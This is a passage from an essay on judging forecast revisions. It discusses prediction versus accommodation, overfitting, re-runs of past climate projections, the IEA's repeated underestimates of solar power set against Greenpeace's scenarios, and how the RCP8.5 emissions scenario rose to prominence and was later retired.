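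The case against accommodation is that the builder has made a good fit inevitable. If the institute reads its growth rate off the sales figures, any figures would have produced some growth rate, so they could not have shown the institute to be wrong. In Worrall's version of this view, what matters is how the builder used the evidence. He explicitly denies, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, that it matters whether the evidence or the theory came first. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd path for decades when Einstein explained it, but it could still support his theory because he had not used it to construct the theory.

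Colin Howson's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, uses an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, finds that 30% are black, and proposes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. They built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, and the draws are excellent evidence for it. It also makes little sense to say that the draws had no chance of refuting it, because they could have come out differently.

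The example doesn't refute all of Worrall's case. The draws support the 30%, but they don't support the background assumption that someone is drawing fairly from an urn, since any proportion of black tickets would have been compatible with it. After a miss, people usually argue about the background assumption. They don't doubt that the institute can find a growth rate that fits, but they want to know whether it has the right kind of equation.

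Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argue that the same evidence can sometimes both calibrate a model and confirm it. Werndl's slides, *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, give a simple example with two rival models. In the first, a quantity grows in proportion to time (*y* = *mt*), and in the second, it grows with the square of time (*y* = *nt*²). Suppose that measurements at times 1, 2 and 3 give 2, 4 and 6. These measurements fix *m* at 2 and also favour the first model, because the second model's closest fit is about 0.7, 2.9 and 6.6. The first model could still have failed even though its slope was adjustable, since no slope would have fitted measurements of 2, 8 and 18.

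Climate scientists adjust uncertain settings in their models to match measurements. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate models, calibration, and confirmation*, argue that testing the models against the same data is entirely proper if one compares how probable the models make the data, though many hold that the test requires separate data. In such a comparison, fitting the data counts little in favor of a model that could have fitted almost anything, because that model gave each of the many possible outcomes only a small probability. Steele and Werndl accept that strong claims about the reliability of climate models are often unwarranted, but they attribute this to difficulties other than using the data twice.

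Forecasters who rebuild a model in a hurry rarely make such a careful comparison, so they risk overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as part of the pattern. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, put this risk at the centre of the dispute. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the builder does not guard against overfitting.

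For example, suppose electric cars made up 3%, 5%, 8% and 14% of sales in the four years from 2019 to 2022. A cubic equation has four adjustable numbers, so it can match all four shares exactly. If the institute extends the curve, it gets 25% in 2023, 43% in 2024, 70% in 2025 and 108% in 2026. If the registry then corrects the 2019 share from 3% to 4%, a new cubic also fits the four years exactly but gives 88% in 2026. A correction of one percentage point has moved the 2026 forecast by twenty, so the exact fit was little reason to trust the forecast.

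Cross-validation offers some protection. The institute leaves out one year, fits the equation to the others, checks how well it predicts the missing year, and repeats this for every year. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, found that this method keeps part of the intuitive rule against using evidence twice. But the analyst still knows what happened in the missing year. If the institute tried twenty equations and reported the one that did best, that equation's cross-validation score is partly the result of selection.

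A dated prediction is more useful to outsiders because they rarely know how many equations the institute tried. In Patrick Maher's example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, one person sees 99 coin tosses and recites the results, while another announces the same 99 results beforehand. Both then predict heads on the next toss. Most people trust the second person more, because the earlier success suggests a reliable method. A reader who can't inspect the method can use the order of events as a clue to how good it is, though Worrall may be right that the order has no scientific significance of its own here.

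This is also why presenting an accommodation as a prediction is a serious matter. In *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013), one of the imaginary scientists does this, and the natural complaint is that she claims more support for her results than she has. A forecaster who says "our model shows 14% for 2022" without adding that the institute built the model in 2023 makes the same false claim.

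### Running the old model again

Re-running the old model with the observed inputs tests it without fitting anything to the outcome. If the new result matches the outcome, the miss came from wrong inputs; otherwise, the model has a structural error.

Climate science has the best-known test of this type. A warming projection depends on how strongly the model's climate responds to greenhouse gases and other influences, and on the levels of those influences that the modellers assume. A model with perfect physics would still project the wrong warming if its builders had assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did (RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, 2019). In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) separated these two sources of error for projections going back to 1970.

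1. They searched for early papers that gave both a future temperature path and the assumed carbon dioxide behind it, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which made 17.
2. They compared each projected warming rate with the observed one, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection. They called the two consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 passed, four had projected too much warming and three too little.
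3. They recovered the radiative forcing that each projection had assumed. Forcing measures how far greenhouse gases, pollution particles and other influences upset the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it, in watts per square metre. In eight projections it had grown significantly faster or slower than in reality.
4. They divided warming by forcing, for the projections and for the real climate, and compared the results. This time 14 of the 17 passed.

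The ratio in the last step is the "implied transient climate response":

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is roughly the warming that a steady doubling would cause. A model that projected 1.5 degrees of warming because it assumed 50% too much forcing has the same implied response as a climate that warmed by one degree.

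Hausfather and colleagues did not run the old models. Their calculation gives the same answer as a re-run only if warming is proportional to forcing, which is a reasonable approximation when forcing grows steadily. The approximation fails for Scenario C, one of the projections that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988, which assumed that forcing would stay roughly constant after 2000. Because the oceans were still catching up with the earlier increase, the projected temperature kept rising while forcing hardly did, and the ratio of warming to forcing came out too high. The same model passed when Hausfather and colleagues tested it with Hansen's other two scenarios, so the failure is probably in the method.

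The correction raised the count from ten to 14, but it did not improve every projection. Hausfather and colleagues gave each one a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Of the 17 projections, eight scored higher after the correction, eight scored lower and one stayed the same. J. Murray Mitchell's projection from 1970 fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Like several others of its time, it left out the delay caused by the oceans, which made it warm too quickly. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made it warm too slowly, and the errors had largely cancelled out. A re-run can therefore show that a forecast was right by luck, as well as that another was wrong because of bad inputs.

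The corrected test is also easier to pass in one respect. Scientists know past forcing less precisely than past temperature, and the wider margin of error lets more projections count as consistent. After the correction, the uncertainty range for the skill of Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection ran from −0.11 to 0.94, so wide that the comparison barely tested the projection.

A successful re-run supports only the claim "my old model, properly run, implied X". Hansen's Scenario B, which he had called perhaps the most plausible of his three, projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Anyone who used it as a temperature forecast got a poor one, whatever caused the error. Hausfather and colleagues argue that climate modellers can't be expected to predict emissions, which depend on human choices, and Hansen had set out three emissions paths to make that clear. A forecaster whose job includes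 predicting the inputs can't use that defence. If an institute predicts when electric cars will reach half of sales, the battery prices it assumes are part of its forecast.

The IPCC included a version of the comparison in its 2021 report, in a figure titled *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

### Giving some models less weight

The same IPCC report had to deal with models that seemed wrong about the future, for which no re-run was yet possible. A model's climate sensitivity is the warming it eventually produces if carbon dioxide doubles. In the newest generation of models, this ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees Celsius, and those at the upper end became known as "hot" models. The IPCC's best estimate was 3 degrees, and it considered a sensitivity above 5 degrees very unlikely.

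The IPCC estimated climate sensitivity from the physics of clouds and other processes, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and evidence of temperatures in the distant past. Its earlier reports had based projections of future warming mainly on the spread of the models. In 2021, for the first time, it combined the models with observed warming and its separate estimate of sensitivity, so the hot models had less influence on the headline projections.

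Most of the IPCC's evidence came from outside the models under suspicion, and its range also counted against models with very low sensitivity. This is the best answer to a critic who could say that the IPCC protected an old consensus by discarding results it found implausible. The hot models' results also stayed on record for anyone to use. The evidence was not perfectly independent, since some modelling groups had already adjusted their models to match the past century's warming. That warming is also a loose constraint, because pollution particles may have hidden part of the effect of greenhouse gases. Evidence from ancient climates is valuable here because it does not share these weaknesses, though it has its own uncertainties.

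If the IPCC had excluded the hot models only because they disagreed with the others, it would have learned nothing about which group was right. The institute would make that mistake if it dropped its two most optimistic specialists because their forecasts were far from the median.

### Dividing up a revision

Economists who estimate growth in the current quarter, before the official figure exists, have to explain their revisions every week or so. They call these estimates nowcasts. Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno published a widely used method for explaining the revisions in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on datasets with arbitrary pattern of missing data* (2014). The model predicts each new statistic before its release. The "news" is the difference between the released figure and that prediction, and the nowcast changes by the news multiplied by a weight:

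effect on the nowcast = weight × (released figure − predicted figure)

Suppose a nowcast of growth stands at 2.0%. The model predicts that industrial production will rise by 0.5%, but the statistics office reports 0.1%. If the model gives this 0.4-point shortfall a weight of 0.3, the release lowers the nowcast by 0.12 points. A release that matches the model's prediction doesn't change the nowcast, even if newspapers treat it as dramatic.

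In practice, statistics offices also correct figures they have already published, and economists re-estimate the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the weights. To separate these effects, the economists first run the old model on the corrected old data, then add the new releases, and finally switch to the new parameters. If corrected export figures lower the nowcast by 0.05 points and the new parameters raise it by 0.03, it ends at 1.86%. Readers can then see that most of the fall came from the economy and very little from the model.

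Long-range forecasters can do the same, with extra steps for changes in the definition, the panel and the forecaster's own judgement. But when one change alters the effect of another, the amount attributed to each depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the institute's forecast for 2030 rises from 10% of sales to 60%, because lower battery prices double any forecast and the new equation triples it. Lower prices account for 10 percentage points of the rise if they are entered first, and 30 if they are entered second.

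| Order of changes | Path of the forecast | Due to prices | Due to the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, then equation | 10% → 20% → 60% | 10 points | 40 points |
| Equation, then prices | 10% → 30% → 60% | 30 points | 20 points |

The institute can report, without any arithmetical error, that prices caused either a fifth or three-fifths of the revision, depending on the order in which it applies the changes. An institute that wants to say its old model was basically sound will prefer the order that gives three-fifths, and a critic will prefer the one that gives a fifth.

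Hansen's Scenario B has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of reality, and its warming was 54% too high. If the two errors multiply, the response to forcing was about 21% too strong (1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21). The forcing error then accounts for 27 of the 54 points if we add it to the real climate first, and 33 if we add the response error first.

One can average each change's effect over all possible orders. This average, called the Shapley value, attributes 20 points to prices and 30 to the equation in the institute's case. It treats both changes equally, but it is still a convention. It is more informative to report that prices alone account for 10 points, the equation alone for 20, and their interaction for the remaining 20. If the conclusion about who was right depends on the order, the forecaster should say so.

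### The tests

The tests below combine these methods with the numerical rules for revisions. They apply separately to the new forecast and to the forecaster's account of the old one, because a forecaster can misdescribe the old forecast even when the new one is right.

1. The vintage test: do the conditions, dates and probabilities that the forecaster now cites appear in the old forecast as published?
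2. The same-question test: do both vintages use the same definition, conditions, measuring instrument, panel and type of central forecast? If not, how much of the revision remains after converting them to a common basis?
3. The evidence test: can the forecaster point to evidence, new since the old vintage, that is strong enough to justify the change in the odds?
4. The foreseeability test: could someone have predicted the revision from earlier revisions, from events the forecaster already expected, or from the mere passing of time?
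5. The tail-count test: in the full list of the forecaster's tail forecasts, including those that stayed remote, have more become central than calibration allows?
6. The re-run test: does the old model, unchanged, match the outcome when someone enters the observed inputs? Were those inputs part of what the forecaster had promised to predict?
7. The independent-evidence test: is there evidence against the blamed assumption, or against the down-weighted model, apart from the miss itself?
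8. The new-prediction test: does the repaired model predict something that the old one did not, by a stated date, and has it come true?
9. The attribution test: how much of the revision comes from data, inputs, model structure, definitions and judgement, and does the answer survive a change in the order?
10. The rival test: would the forecaster accept the same defence from a rival, or look for the same fault in a forecast that had come true?

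## Solar power: an outlier that proved closer than the standard outlook

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has published enough editions of its annual *World Energy Outlook* to make these tests possible. The report sets out several scenarios for the world's energy supply, and the agency has changed the one that most readers take as the expected future. In the 2000s this was the Reference Scenario, which counted only policies already in force. It was replaced by the New Policies Scenario, which also counted some planned policies and which the agency renamed the Stated Policies Scenario in 2019.

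The environmental group Greenpeace published rival scenarios under the title *Energy [R]evolution*. Teske, Zervos and colleagues (2010) wrote one edition for Greenpeace and the European Renewable Energy Council, an industry body, with modelling by the German research centre DLR. Both sponsors wanted more renewable energy, so readers had some reason to treat the edition as advocacy, but its solar figures came much closer to actual capacity than the agency's did. The table gives total solar capacity in gigawatts (GW). Some of the agency's figures are interpolated between the years it published.

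| Scenario and edition | For 2020 | For 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA Reference, 2009 | 80 | – |
| Greenpeace standard and advanced, 2010 | 335 and 439 | – |
| Greenpeace advanced, 2015 | 844 | 2,000 |
| IEA New Policies, 2016 | 481 | 715 |
| IEA Stated Policies, 2022 | – | 1,491 |
| Actual | 773 | about 2,750 |

The agency's 2009 figure for 2020 was too low by a factor of almost ten, and Greenpeace's figures from 2010 were too low by a factor of about two. The actual figure for 2025, about 2,750 GW, is the sum of capacity in 2023 and the additions of the next two years. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, put capacity in 2023 at 1,610 GW. The world then added roughly 540 GW in 2024 and 600 GW in 2025. The 600 GW is three-quarters of the 800 GW of new renewable capacity that the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reported in *Ηλιακή ενέργεια*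 (2026).

Many of the projections count the power that solar plants can feed into the grid, while the actual figures count the rated output of the panels, which is usually somewhat higher. This difference is far too small to explain a factor of two, let alone ten, but it does mean that Greenpeace's 844 GW for 2020 was a bigger overestimate than it looks.

### The flat line

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the International Energy Agency's missed solar projections famous with a chart of the capacity added each year. The line for actual additions climbs steeply, while the lines for the projections in successive editions of the agency's outlook branch off it and stay nearly flat. When Hoekstra updated the chart in November 2018, the agency had just projected that yearly additions would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality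 of solar PV* (2018).

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes how the agency produced the lines in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each year it raised its starting point to match the latest data, then held additions roughly constant. The hypothetical institute's old equation, which added the same number of electric cars every year, had the same fault.

Suppose the world adds 100 GW of solar capacity this year and 30% more each year after that. A modeller who assumes constant additions projects 500 GW over the next five years, but the actual total is 1,176 GW. A year later, the modeller enters the new figure of 130 GW and projects 650 GW over the following five years, but the actual total is 1,528 GW. Both projections are 57% too low because the modeller updates the level of annual additions but still assumes they won't grow.

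This makes the next revision foreseeable. The agency's main scenario put solar capacity in 2030 at 184 GW in the 2009 edition, 949 GW in 2016, 2,019 GW in 2020, 2,550 GW in 2021 and 3,020 GW in 2022. If the world kept building at its 2025 pace, it would pass 3,020 GW in 2026.

All four revisions went up, which is the pattern Nordhaus's test is designed to detect. But they concern a single technology, and the first also includes the change from the Reference to the New Policies Scenario. The flat lines are better evidence, because anyone who saw one and thought solar additions would probably keep growing could predict that the next edition would be higher.

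Koomey also found the flat line hard to reconcile with falling costs. The price of solar panels has historically fallen 20–25% each time cumulative production has doubled. If the world had about 500 GW and added 100 GW a year for twenty years, the total would double more than twice, and costs would fall by 40–50%. It would be odd if annual purchases did not rise in response. Koomey suspected the agency's model contained arbitrary limits on solar and wind power, like those he and his colleagues had once found in a US government model, but he did not have the agency's model to examine.

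A simple extrapolation would have done better for a while. *Solar Generation*, a joint report by Greenpeace and the European solar industry's association (EPIA), lists total solar capacity as 1.8 GW in 2001 and 22.9 GW in 2009, growth of 38% a year. Continuing at that rate gives 777 GW in 2020, almost exactly the true figure, but about 3,860 GW in 2025, which is 40% too high. Someone who picks this extrapolation today also has the benefit of knowing which curve fit, and in 2009 it was reasonable to think that such growth could not last.

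### What the agency got right

*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), by Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland, compares every edition of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. It separates scenarios that continue current policy from normative ones, which are built backward from a goal such as limiting global warming. The researchers explain in pv magazine that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it badly underestimated solar power throughout. In the 2022 edition's most ambitious scenario, solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040. By the researchers' count, the world already added 593 GW in 2024.

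Lopez and colleagues favour energy systems that run entirely on renewables. Pielke, who has no such commitment, read their data in *Hits and Misses* (2025) and agreed with them about both demand and solar. He points out that between 2006 and 2008 the agency projected an enormous expansion of coal power, and that by 2010 it had cut that projection substantially, so it could change the direction of a projection quickly. Falling renewable costs later helped to retire RCP8.5, a climate scenario built on heavy coal use.

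Others think the errors lean one way. According to the University of Technology Sydney, Sven Teske reviewed the editions from 2000 to 2020 and concluded that the agency had overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture and underestimated renewables. Teske was also the lead author of Greenpeace's scenarios, so he was reviewing a rival's work. *The gravity of status quo* (2020), a review of the agency's methods, also finds a bias in favour of fossil fuels. Such a bias need not be deliberate, since a model that assumes little change will tend to favour energy sources that are already large.

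### How much of the miss was policy?

The IEA's defence is that it never made a forecast. *Context and scenario design* states that "none of the scenarios are forecasts", and in the 2024 edition the IEA says they are meant to inform decision-makers, not to predict what they will do. On this view, solar power outgrew the scenarios because governments adopted policies that the IEA had deliberately left out.

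The defence passes the vintage test because the agency attached the condition before anyone knew the outcome. Even critics accepted this at the time, with de Vos and de Jager (2014) calling the outlook a sketch of possible pathways in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables*. The defence fits awkwardly with the agency's description of the outlook, quoted by Energy Monitor, as the world's most authoritative source of "analysis and projections", although projections can be conditional.

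However, the condition covers only policy. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024) bases the Stated Policies Scenario on policy settings, market data and technology costs. The agency makes its own judgements about how fast costs will fall and how buyers will respond, just as battery prices were part of the institute's forecast.

The defence also doesn't apply to the agency's yearly report on renewables, which the agency does call a forecast. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief, tracked the agency's forecasts of how much renewable capacity the world would add between 2022 and 2026. The figure was 1,092 GW in the 2020 report, 1,496 GW in 2021 and 1,920 GW in 2022. The agency attributed the last increase to the energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine and to the policies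 that followed. That may well be right, but the 2021 report, published before the invasion, had already raised the forecast by almost as much (404 GW).

Even the highest of the three forecasts was too low. The world added 560 GW of renewables in 2023 and 800 GW in 2025. Together with about 540 GW of solar in 2024, that makes about 1,900 GW, not counting 2022, 2026 or the wind and hydropower built in 2024.

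The ideal way to measure how much of the miss came from policy would be to re-run an old edition with the policies that governments later adopted. The agency's stricter scenarios offer a rough substitute. In the 2016 edition, a scenario with policies strong enough to keep carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million had 814 GW of solar in 2025, compared with 715 GW in the New Policies Scenario. The real figure was about 2,000 GW higher than either, so stronger policy, as the agency modelled it, closed about a twentieth of the gap.

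The 2022 edition supports the same conclusion. The agency's scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050 put solar capacity at 1,938 GW in 2025. Actual capacity exceeded that by about 800 GW, even though the world hadn't adopted anything like the scenario's policies.

One weakness of this comparison is that a normative scenario can reach its goal with technologies other than solar. The agency's normative scenarios relied on rapid growth in nuclear power, but Pielke found that nuclear growth has fallen short of every one of them since 2010. The policies governments adopted also differed from the modelled ones, because many targeted solar power directly. A subsidy for panels or panel factories can do more for solar than a general climate target.

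Governments also underestimated the growth. The Dutch government's national plan had assumed 1.8 GW of new solar capacity a year, but installers added nearly 3 GW in 2020, as pv magazine (2021) reported, and the markets in Germany and Spain also exceeded official targets. An agency that copied these targets into its forecast would have forecast too little growth. Policy may still have contributed to the growth beyond the targets, since buyers may have been responding to subsidies from those same governments.

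Policy clearly matters in some revisions. After the Trump administration cut support for clean energy, the IEA lowered its projection of US renewable capacity in 2035 by 30% between the 2024 and 2025 editions, according to IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* (2025).

Policy and cost are also hard to separate because each affects the other. Subsidies create demand, demand lowers costs, and lower costs bring in buyers who need no subsidy. This interaction may be the largest part of the forecasting error, and a model that assumes flat additions leaves most of it out. Even if new policies started the growth, the agency's assumptions about cost and growth kept its scenarios from reflecting it. Calling the projections scenarios does not excuse this error, which is mainly structural.

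### Was Greenpeace right for the right reasons?

In 2015 the Meister Consultants Group compared old projections of wind and solar power with what happened and found that only the most aggressive, such as Greenpeace's, had been close. Motherboard's *Guess who accurately predicted the explosion of the clean energy market* was one of several articles to celebrate the result. Greenpeace's 2010 scenario for wind power also followed actual growth almost exactly, according to CleanTechnica's *Greenpeace Aces Renewable Energy Forecasts. Surprised?* (2015).

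But Greenpeace's scenarios were conditional too. Vorrath notes in *Graph of the Day* that they assumed drastic changes in policy, business and the structure of the energy system. If solar power grew as projected without most of those changes, Greenpeace was wrong about what that growth required, even though it projected the amount correctly.

The rest of the energy system provides a check. Greenpeace expected renewables to replace fossil fuels, but so far renewables have mostly been added alongside them. Its 2011 analysis, *The silent Energy [R]evolution*, counted 430 GW of new wind and solar power between 2000 and 2010, but more than 475 GW of new coal plants. Emissions have diverged further from what Greenpeace expected. According to an article on the blog Clear The Air, a weak source, Greenpeace's 2008 scenario put global emissions in 2030 at 2% below their 2000 level. The IEA puts energy-related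 emissions at 25 billion tonnes in 2000 and 38 billion in 2024, so they would have to fall by more than a third in six years to match the scenario.

Energy demand rose by nearly 60% over the same period, and the use of every fossil fuel was still increasing in 2024. Greenpeace's emissions path allowed for little of this growth. The conventional outlook was more accurate here, since the agency's main scenarios had followed total demand closely.

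Greenpeace seems to have been right about one important thing, that solar and wind power could keep growing rapidly as they became cheaper. But it learned this slowly, and its early forecasts, like the agency's, were too low. *Solar Generation* acknowledges that every year since 2001 the market had outgrown the predictions of both Greenpeace and the industry.

It also matters that people picked out Greenpeace afterwards, because other ambitious scenarios did worse. A 2017 LUT University scenario projected 1,168 GW of solar in 2020, about 50% more than the world installed. Greenpeace attached no probabilities to its scenarios, so we can't use calibration to measure how much of its success was skill. Its wind projection suggests that it was more than luck, though both technologies benefited from the same trend.

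### The return of the Current Policies Scenario

The agency used to publish a Current Policies Scenario, which left out policies that governments had planned but not yet put in place. It dropped the scenario in 2020, saying it was "difficult to imagine" that path prevailing. Evans and Nam (2025) recount in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* that the agency brought it back in 2025 under heavy pressure from the United States, which provides 14% of its budget. In this scenario, oil and gas demand keeps rising and global warming reaches 2.9°C by 2100, compared with 2.5°C under stated policies.

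Warming in the 2025 Current Policies Scenario is half a degree higher than the 2.4°C in the main scenario of 2024. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two scenarios' different assumptions about policy. Under the same assumptions, the agency's estimate rose by a tenth of a degree. The agency kept both scenarios and labelled them clearly, so this was not reinterpretation. Some American critics nonetheless presented the Current Policies Scenario as a forecast.

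The two scenarios differ in more than policy, because the agency says the current-policies scenario also reflects a "generally cautious perspective" on how fast new technologies can spread. In the 2025 edition, solar additions under current policies stall at about 540 GW a year until 2035, which repeats Hoekstra's flat line. This time the agency gave a reason, which pv magazine reports was largely the difficulty of fitting more solar power into electricity grids. The world added about 600 GW in the first year of the forecast.

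According to Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, the main scenarios changed little in the 2026 edition, despite the oil shock that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Solar panels generated 2,723 terawatt-hours in 2025. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) gives 8,347 for 2035 under current policies and 9,381 under stated policies. These figures imply average increases of about 560 and 670 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 600 in 2025, so neither scenario has solar power growing much faster than it already does.

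The agency's actual forecast also looks flat. WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency expected the world to add almost 4,800 GW of renewables from 2026 to 2031. That averages about 800 GW a year, the amount added in 2025. The forecast could be right this time, because China accounted for more than 60% of additions in 2025 and has since changed its renewable energy policies. The agency expects growth elsewhere to make up for a smaller Chinese share. Annual additions well above 800 GW in 2027 and 2028 would suggest that it has underestimated growth again.

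## The high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5: from upper bound to expected future to implausible

Many readers of the International Energy Agency's outlook mistook a conditional scenario with too little solar power for a forecast. RCP8.5, a climate scenario with too much coal, began as the top of a range, but climate researchers and journalists similarly came to treat it as the future the world should expect. Climate modellers dropped it in 2026 because its emissions were no longer plausible.

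### A very high baseline

Climate models need a scenario of future emissions to project warming. In the late 2000s, after the IPCC asked for new scenarios, researchers chose four from the published literature and turned them into the Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100, so RCP8.5 ends the century at 8.5 watts per square metre. The designers wanted the four to span the published range, with gaps wide enough for climate models to give clearly different results. They chose an even number so that no scenario would be the obvious middle one, and they warned users that none of the four was a forecast.

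Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) described the highest of them in *RCP 8.5*. It is a baseline scenario, in which governments do nothing specifically to limit climate change. Population reaches 12 billion, incomes grow slowly and clean technology improves little. Greenhouse gas emissions triple between 2000 and 2100, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Coal use grows almost tenfold, although later accounts usually say fivefold.

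Some of these assumptions were pessimistic even in 2011. In RCP8.5, the energy needed to produce a dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, but it had fallen by about 1% a year between 1940 and 2000. Over a century, the slower rate leaves the world using about 65% more energy for the same output. The cost of renewable energy in the scenario falls by less than 10% each time capacity doubles, whereas the price of solar panels had historically fallen by 20–25%. After five doublings, a 10% fall each time leaves the cost at 59% of its original level, compared with 33% for a 20% fall.

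Riahi and colleagues openly described RCP8.5's emissions as high even compared with other baselines. Its forcing was near the 90th percentile of published baselines, though the designers could still find about 40 scenarios with similar forcing.

Modellers don't draw scenarios at random from possible futures, so a scenario's percentile among published scenarios isn't a probability. But suppose someone in 2011 had treated it as one, and had also thought there was an even chance that the world would go without climate policy for a century. If policy would have prevented emissions as high as those in RCP8.5, that person would have put the chance of reaching them at 10% of 50%, or 5%. They would then have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to consider that outcome as likely as not.

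### How the top of the range became the expected future

No such evidence arrived. The numbers in RCP8.5 stayed the same, and people changed what they took them to mean.

The label "business as usual" caused much of the confusion. Riahi and colleagues used it before later studies did, calling RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Modellers used the phrase to mean a world without climate policy, and "high-emission" marked RCP8.5 as unusual among such scenarios. Most other people take "business as usual" to mean what happens if everyone carries on as before. A reader who takes it that way and overlooks "high-emission" will mistake a scenario that assumes no climate policy for a prediction.

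The set of scenarios encouraged this, because only one of the four, RCP8.5, was unambiguously a baseline, meaning a scenario without climate policy. RCP2.6 and RCP4.5 included climate policy, and RCP6 could serve as either a medium baseline or a weak-policy case. A researcher comparing futures with and without climate policy would naturally use RCP8.5 for the one without. The comparison was legitimate as long as the researcher added that most baselines had lower emissions, ending the century at 55 to 73 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, close to RCP6.

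By 2019 the looser meaning was common. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, reported that a sizeable portion of recent studies on climate impacts had focused on RCP8.5. He noted that people often called it business as usual, which suggested that it was the likely result of no concerted effort to cut emissions. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* mixes the two meanings, calling RCP8.5 the "highest risk projection" and also describing it as a glimpse of a business-as-usual world.

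Treating RCP8.5 as the expected future had the same effect as a large revision, though no forecaster had published a new number. Someone who read only climate impact studies could have concluded that scientists now expected four or five degrees of warming, when they had only assumed it. This was not reinterpretation after the fact, because nobody knew what emissions would be in 2100.

### The dispute of 2017 to 2020

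The first prominent objection came in 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, a scenario where factories even turn coal into vehicle fuel as oil runs short. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) describe this as the start of a decade of criticism in which two of them took part.

In 2019, Ritchie and Zeke Hausfather argued in the Breakthrough Institute's *A 3C World Is Now "Business as Usual"* that the world was on course for about 3°C of warming by 2100, well below the 4–5°C in many baselines that researchers were still using. Their estimate assumed the policies and commitments then in place, while the baselines assumed no climate policy. Part of the drop from 4–5°C therefore came from changing the policy assumption, though theirs was closer to what most people mean by "business as usual".

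In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. The climate scientist Michael Mann replied the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020). He noted that the commentary resembled the Breakthrough article, and that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on that article. His worry about how people use the claim is fair, but it has no bearing on whether RCP8.5 was likely.

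On RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt wrote that he was happy to drop the term "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but that doing so was "not very substantive". He proposed judging such complaints by how much published work they would require rewriting, from a sentence or two up to entire papers. By that test, a study of how four degrees of warming would affect maize would need to change the scenario's label at most, but a study that estimates the benefits of climate policy by comparing it with RCP8.5 may need to recalculate them, because their size depends on the baseline.

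Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 in 2020, arguing that actual cumulative emissions had tracked it. In reply, critics applied the same method to the newer generation of scenarios and reported that two with much lower emissions matched near-term totals far better than RCP8.5's successor did.

Even a perfect match between recent emissions and RCP8.5 would have been weak evidence about 2100. Scenarios start from the same recent data and take decades to separate, so a match over fifteen years would be about as likely under scenarios with very different endings (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Fifteen years at today's rate of roughly 39 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would make up only 8% of the roughly 7,300 billion tonnes in RCP8.5 over the century. The match is more useful for near-term work, since a study of warming up to 2030 loses little by using RCP8.5.

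### The retirement

Modelling groups run the same scenarios in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) to compare results. In its sixth round, SSP5-8.5 replaced RCP8.5 at the top of the range. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new scenarios for the seventh round, none at the level of SSP5-8.5. They wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

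They call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is not negligible, which they describe as a subjective judgement. They decline to give any scenario a probability because doing so would require choices on which researchers disagree. Nobody gave RCP8.5 a probability in 2011 either, so it is impossible to check whether the evidence was strong enough to justify the size of the change. But there was new evidence this time, unlike when RCP8.5 became the expected future.

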